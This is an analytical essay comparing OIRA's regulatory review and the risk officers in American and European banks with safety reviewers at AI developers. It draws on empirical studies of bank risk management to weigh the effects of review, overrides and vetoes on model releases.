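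In both government and companies, overruling cautious specialists tends to leave the public with more risk. But OIRA can overrule them by waiting, while a chief executive has to act. OIRA's two-and-a-half-year hold on the silica rule is therefore weak evidence of how executives will treat a reviewer's warning. It is better evidence of how an office may use an open-ended power to stop things. At an AI developer, the safety reviewers would hold that power if they had a veto. Their place in the process is also like OIRA's, since they examine the product team's proposal before it goes out.

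The chilling effect of review also works in the opposite direction at companies. Heinzerling thought OIRA discouraged EPA from pursuing ideas for protecting the environment. If engineers at an AI developer drop dangerous designs because they expect the safety reviewers to reject them, the public is probably better off.

The reversal is only partial, because OIRA has pressed agencies since 2025 to repeal rules quickly. An agency scientist facing that pressure who wants to keep a limit on a pollutant is in much the same position as a safety reviewer who wants to hold back a model. But the main studies of OIRA's effects all predate that campaign.

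### Six differences between OIRA and a developer's leaders

| | OIRA | Leaders of an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| What do they review? | Rules that restrict other people | The company's own product |
| What happens if review stalls? | Usually no rule, whatever the deadline says | Often a release; at OpenAI, leaders can decide without the reviewers |
| Who gains from an override? | Regulated industries, and sometimes the President | The company and its leaders |
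| Who checks from outside? | Courts can strike down the final rule, and OIRA keeps a public log | Regulators, mostly after release; there is no public log |
| How long does review take? | About two and a half months | Often days or weeks |
| Can they undo the decision? | Yes, but it may take years | They can withdraw a model from their own servers in hours, but not one whose weights they have published |

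The costs of a government rule fall on companies that can afford lobbyists, while its benefits are spread across the public. This helps explain why business groups had more success than public-interest groups in getting OIRA to change rules. An AI release has a similar imbalance, so OIRA is a fairly good guide here, though the imbalance is probably greater for AI. Health advocates could at least ask OIRA for a meeting about silica, but the people a model might harm have no such right before a launch.

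The record of the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) is a much weaker guide to AI developers because delay is the default at OIRA but not at a developer. An OIRA analyst with doubts can hold up a rule by not finishing the review, while a safety reviewer with doubts usually has to persuade somebody before the launch date. Anyone reasoning from OIRA's record would therefore expect too many delays, when a developer is more likely to have too few.

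A chief executive may become richer when a model launches on time, whereas OIRA's staff don't earn a bonus when a rule fails. Self-interested overrides are therefore likely to be more common at companies than OIRA's record suggests. The complaint that specialists are overzealous also applies poorly to companies, because safety reviewers may own shares in the developer and so may gain from a launch themselves.

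The findings about secrecy carry over best to companies. OIRA must disclose its changes and still leaves an incomplete record, so a developer with no comparable duty will probably leave an even less complete one. Courts can review a final rule, as one did with the ozone standard, but a court seems unlikely to review an override at an AI developer unless someone has already suffered harm or broken a law.

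OpenAI released Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days apart, so a review of OIRA's typical length would have lasted from one launch to the next. Sunstein emphasised the benefit of gathering what other departments know, but that takes weeks, and a chief executive with a few days can't do much of it. Leaders could probably learn less from a central review before a launch than OIRA's record suggests, and a safety review would probably cause less delay.

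When harm builds up slowly, a bad release can be easier to correct than a bad decision about a rule. OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o in about a day, while the EPA took four years to return to the ozone limit that President Obama had rejected. For sudden or permanent harm, OIRA's record understates the danger. A delayed rule allows a familiar harm to continue at a rate officials can estimate, but a new model might cause a harm nobody has seen before.

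### Risk officers in American banks

Several of these differences do not apply to banks. Banks review their own business and profit from it directly, and their specialists are trying to stop something rather than start it. A bank's chief risk officer is the executive responsible for all its risks, from bad mortgages to losing trades. Lenders and traders often earn bonuses on business whose losses appear only years later, and the risk officer's job is to object to such business.

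Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed American banking groups that held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. From company filings for 1994 to 2009, they worked out how much standing each bank gave to risk management. Their index combines six facts:

- whether the bank had a chief risk officer or an equivalent
- whether that person was an executive officer
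- whether they were among the five best-paid executives
- how their pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance
- whether the committee met more often than the average for other banks

Ellul and Yerramilli used a statistical method to weight the six facts according to how the facts varied together, so they did not have to decide which mattered most. They then compared the index with each bank's "tail risk" the following year, meaning the average fall in its share price on the worst 5% of trading days. For a typical bank, this was 4.7%.

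Banks with stronger risk management had less tail risk. An increase of one standard deviation in the risk management index, a fairly large but not unusual difference, went with tail risk that was 5.4% lower in comparisons between banks and 13.2% lower in comparisons of the same bank over time. The average fall on a bad day would be about 4.4% or 4.1%, respectively, instead of 4.7%. That is a modest improvement, but it could matter a great deal to a bank close to failure.

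Banks that had scored well in 2005 and 2006 also had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns during the crisis in 2007 and 2008. At first they also seemed to have held fewer of the risky mortgage securities that set off the crisis, but this link was no longer statistically significant once Ellul and Yerramilli controlled more fully for the banks' size.

Outside the crisis years, shareholders of banks with strong risk management did no better than shareholders of other banks. A chief executive who watched the share price would have had no reason to listen to the risk officer until it was too late to do much about a crisis. An AI developer's leaders may face the same problem, since caution costs money in every year without a disaster.

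### Did strong risk officers make banks safer?

A cautious bank may both take fewer risks and promote its risk officer, so the officer's standing may not be what reduces the risk. Comparing each bank with itself over time rules out lasting differences in culture as the explanation, and the link between the officer's standing and lower risk was stronger in that comparison. But a recent scare could still lead a bank to cut its risks and strengthen its controls in the same year.

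To deal with this, Ellul and Yerramilli used the Russian financial crisis of 1998, after which banks generally strengthened their controls. They predicted each bank's later score from how much other banks of similar size had improved, since one bank becoming more cautious could hardly have caused the others to improve. Higher predicted scores were still linked to lower tail risk. The method assumes, however, that banks of similar size had nothing else in common that affected their later risk. That may not hold, because a 1999 law opened new lines of business to banks, and large banks were probably quicker to enter them than small ones. Ellul and Yerramilli believe that both explanations are partly true and very hard to separate.

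They also found some evidence that a bank's culture is hard to change. The banks that did worst in 1998 had weaker risk management over the following decade and did not strengthen it more than other banks did. A frightening incident may not be enough to make a careless company careful.

The index also doesn't show which reform works. Ellul and Yerramilli tested the risk officer's relative pay and the quality of the board's oversight separately, and neither had a significant link with tail risk when they compared each bank with itself over time.

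*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) covers 85 larger American banks. Those whose risk officer reported directly to the board had share returns about 24 percentage points higher than otherwise similar banks between July 2007 and December 2008. Where the officer reported to the chief executive, returns were about 28 points lower. Only seven banks had a risk officer who reported to the board and only six had one who reported to the chief executive, so these differences, though large, are not strong evidence that an AI developer's safety reviewers should report straight to the board.

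A seat among the bank's top executives made no significant difference to returns. The estimates suggest that a bank with a board risk committee did better than one without only if the committee met more than about six times a year. Committees met about four times a year on average.

### When the law requires a risk officer

After the 2008 financial crisis, rules under the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 law that tightened American financial regulation, required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee. Those with at least $50 billion also needed a chief risk officer. Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, used these requirements as an experiment. A bank that is required to appoint a risk officer is less likely to be doing so because it has become more cautious.

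The researchers compared 14 banks that had to create a risk committee with 38 that already had one. Risk fell in both groups after the law, but no further at the banks that had to create a committee. Banks just above the $10 billion threshold were also no safer than those just below it. Four banks had to appoint a risk officer, and their share volatility ended up higher than the comparison implied, by 23% of a typical bank's volatility. That result disappeared when the researchers left out 2008 and 2009, and four banks are too few to support much of a conclusion.

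The comparison could also hide a real benefit at the banks that had to change. Banks that already had committees or risk officers saw a larger rise in risk during the crisis, so their risk had further to fall afterwards.

Even so, the study is a useful warning. Ellul and Yerramilli measured a risk officer's standing, including pay and rank, while Balasubramanyan and colleagues mostly measured whether the officer or committee existed. Both results could be right if a bank can satisfy the law by filling a post and then ignoring whoever holds it. AI companies could likewise set up the internal safety teams they have promised the White House and then ignore them.

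### Risk officers who came to favour risk

A risk officer with influence might also use it badly. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017), in *The Hazards of Expert Control*, argue that risk officers encouraged banks to buy new and untested derivatives (contracts whose value depends on another asset). In an American Sociological Association press release, Pernell explains that risk officers "rebranded themselves". They sought profit by shrinking the bank's margin for error, and derivatives let them bring risk up to the permitted limit. Other managers may also have become less careful because somebody else was now in charge of risk.

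The two teams measured different things, which may explain why this result seems to contradict Ellul and Yerramilli, who studied many of the same years. A bank could hold more derivatives and still lose less on its worst days if it used some of them as insurance or managed the rest well. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with larger derivatives trading operations tended to have stronger risk management, perhaps because they needed it.

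Safety reviewers at AI developers could change in the same way. A reviewer who gains influence by finding ways to get models released may slowly come to see that as the job. OpenAI asked its advisory group to keep its recommendations "non-disruptive". That is reasonable if it means avoiding pointless work, but it also pushes reviewers toward seeing their job this way.

### A bank where risk managers had the final say

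None of these studies tests a veto. *Playing the devil's advocate* (Berg, 2014) comes closest. It examines 76,372 mortgage applications to a large European bank between 2008 and 2011. The bank rewarded loan officers for how much they lent. They could approve safer loans themselves, but a risk manager made the final decision on applications that looked riskier on paper. Risk managers earned a fixed salary, and colleagues blamed them, not the loan officers, if too many borrowers defaulted.

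The bank used sharp cut-offs to decide which applications needed a risk manager's approval, so Berg could compare loans on either side. In one group of large mortgages, 4.36% of the loans just on the safer side defaulted within two years. Only 2.54% of those just past the cut-off did, although the borrowers had worse credit ratings. In May 2009, the bank extended the requirement to more loans, and defaults on those loans dropped abruptly while defaults on other loans did not. Both methods suggest that the risk managers cut defaults by more than half.

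Berg's study provides the strongest evidence of cause and effect among the bank studies, and it bears on the fear that reviewers with a veto will block everything. The risk managers approved about 80% of the applications they saw, partly because they had an informal understanding with the bank that they would accept a certain share. Berg roughly estimates that the loans they rejected would have defaulted about four times as often as those they accepted and would probably have lost the bank money.

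Berg concludes that the risk managers helped more because they had different incentives than because they knew more. They never met the borrowers and judged them from electronic files, and their involvement helped experienced loan officers as much as inexperienced ones. If Berg is right, an AI developer might gain a good deal from giving the final say to someone with no stake in the launch, even if that person is not a specialist such as a virologist.

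Mortgages are much easier to review than AI models, however. The risk managers in Berg's data handled thousands of broadly similar applications, and the bank learned within a couple of years which borrowers had defaulted. A developer releases a handful of major models a year, each different from the last, and may never learn which rejected release would have caused a disaster. Wrongly refusing a mortgage also does far less harm than wrongly blocking a frontier model. The bank's leaders still decided which loans the risk managers saw. They tightened the cut-offs in 2009 and could presumably have loosened them again.

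The bank studies mostly count losses to the bank or its shareholders, so they provide little evidence about overrides that profit a company but harm people outside it. Unlike AI developers, banks also operate under capital rules and permanent government supervision, so some of their restraint may be due to the supervisors.

### Findings from both settings, and from only one

A low refusal rate is weak evidence that reviewers have no effect. In recent years OIRA has changed most drafts without returning any, and the risk managers in Berg's study halved loan defaults while approving most applications. If an AI developer's reviewers almost never advise against a release, they may be powerless, or product teams may be fixing problems before the reviewers have to object.

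Formal authority is also a poor guide to real power in both government and companies. Few agencies would risk using their right to publish a rule when OIRA misses its review deadline. Banks that were required to create risk committees got no measurable benefit from them.

There is weaker evidence, from both settings, that people adjust their proposals to avoid review. Some agencies may have kept their cost estimates below the threshold for OIRA review. Berg's estimate of the risk managers' effect shrank slightly when he used the figures loan officers first entered instead of their final ones, as it would if some officers had altered applications to avoid review. A developer that lets product teams decide whether a new version is a minor update should expect some teams to do the same.

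Other findings come from only one setting. The evidence that a central office rewrites specialists' findings, or blocks a proposal by delaying it for years, comes from government. The only good evidence that reviewers with the final say reduce losses comes from one European bank, and the apparent benefit of reporting to the board rests on data from 13 American banks. Neither setting clearly supports Aghion and Tirole's prediction about experts' effort. The bank data cover titles, pay, meetings and defaults, but not how often an executive overruled a risk officer.
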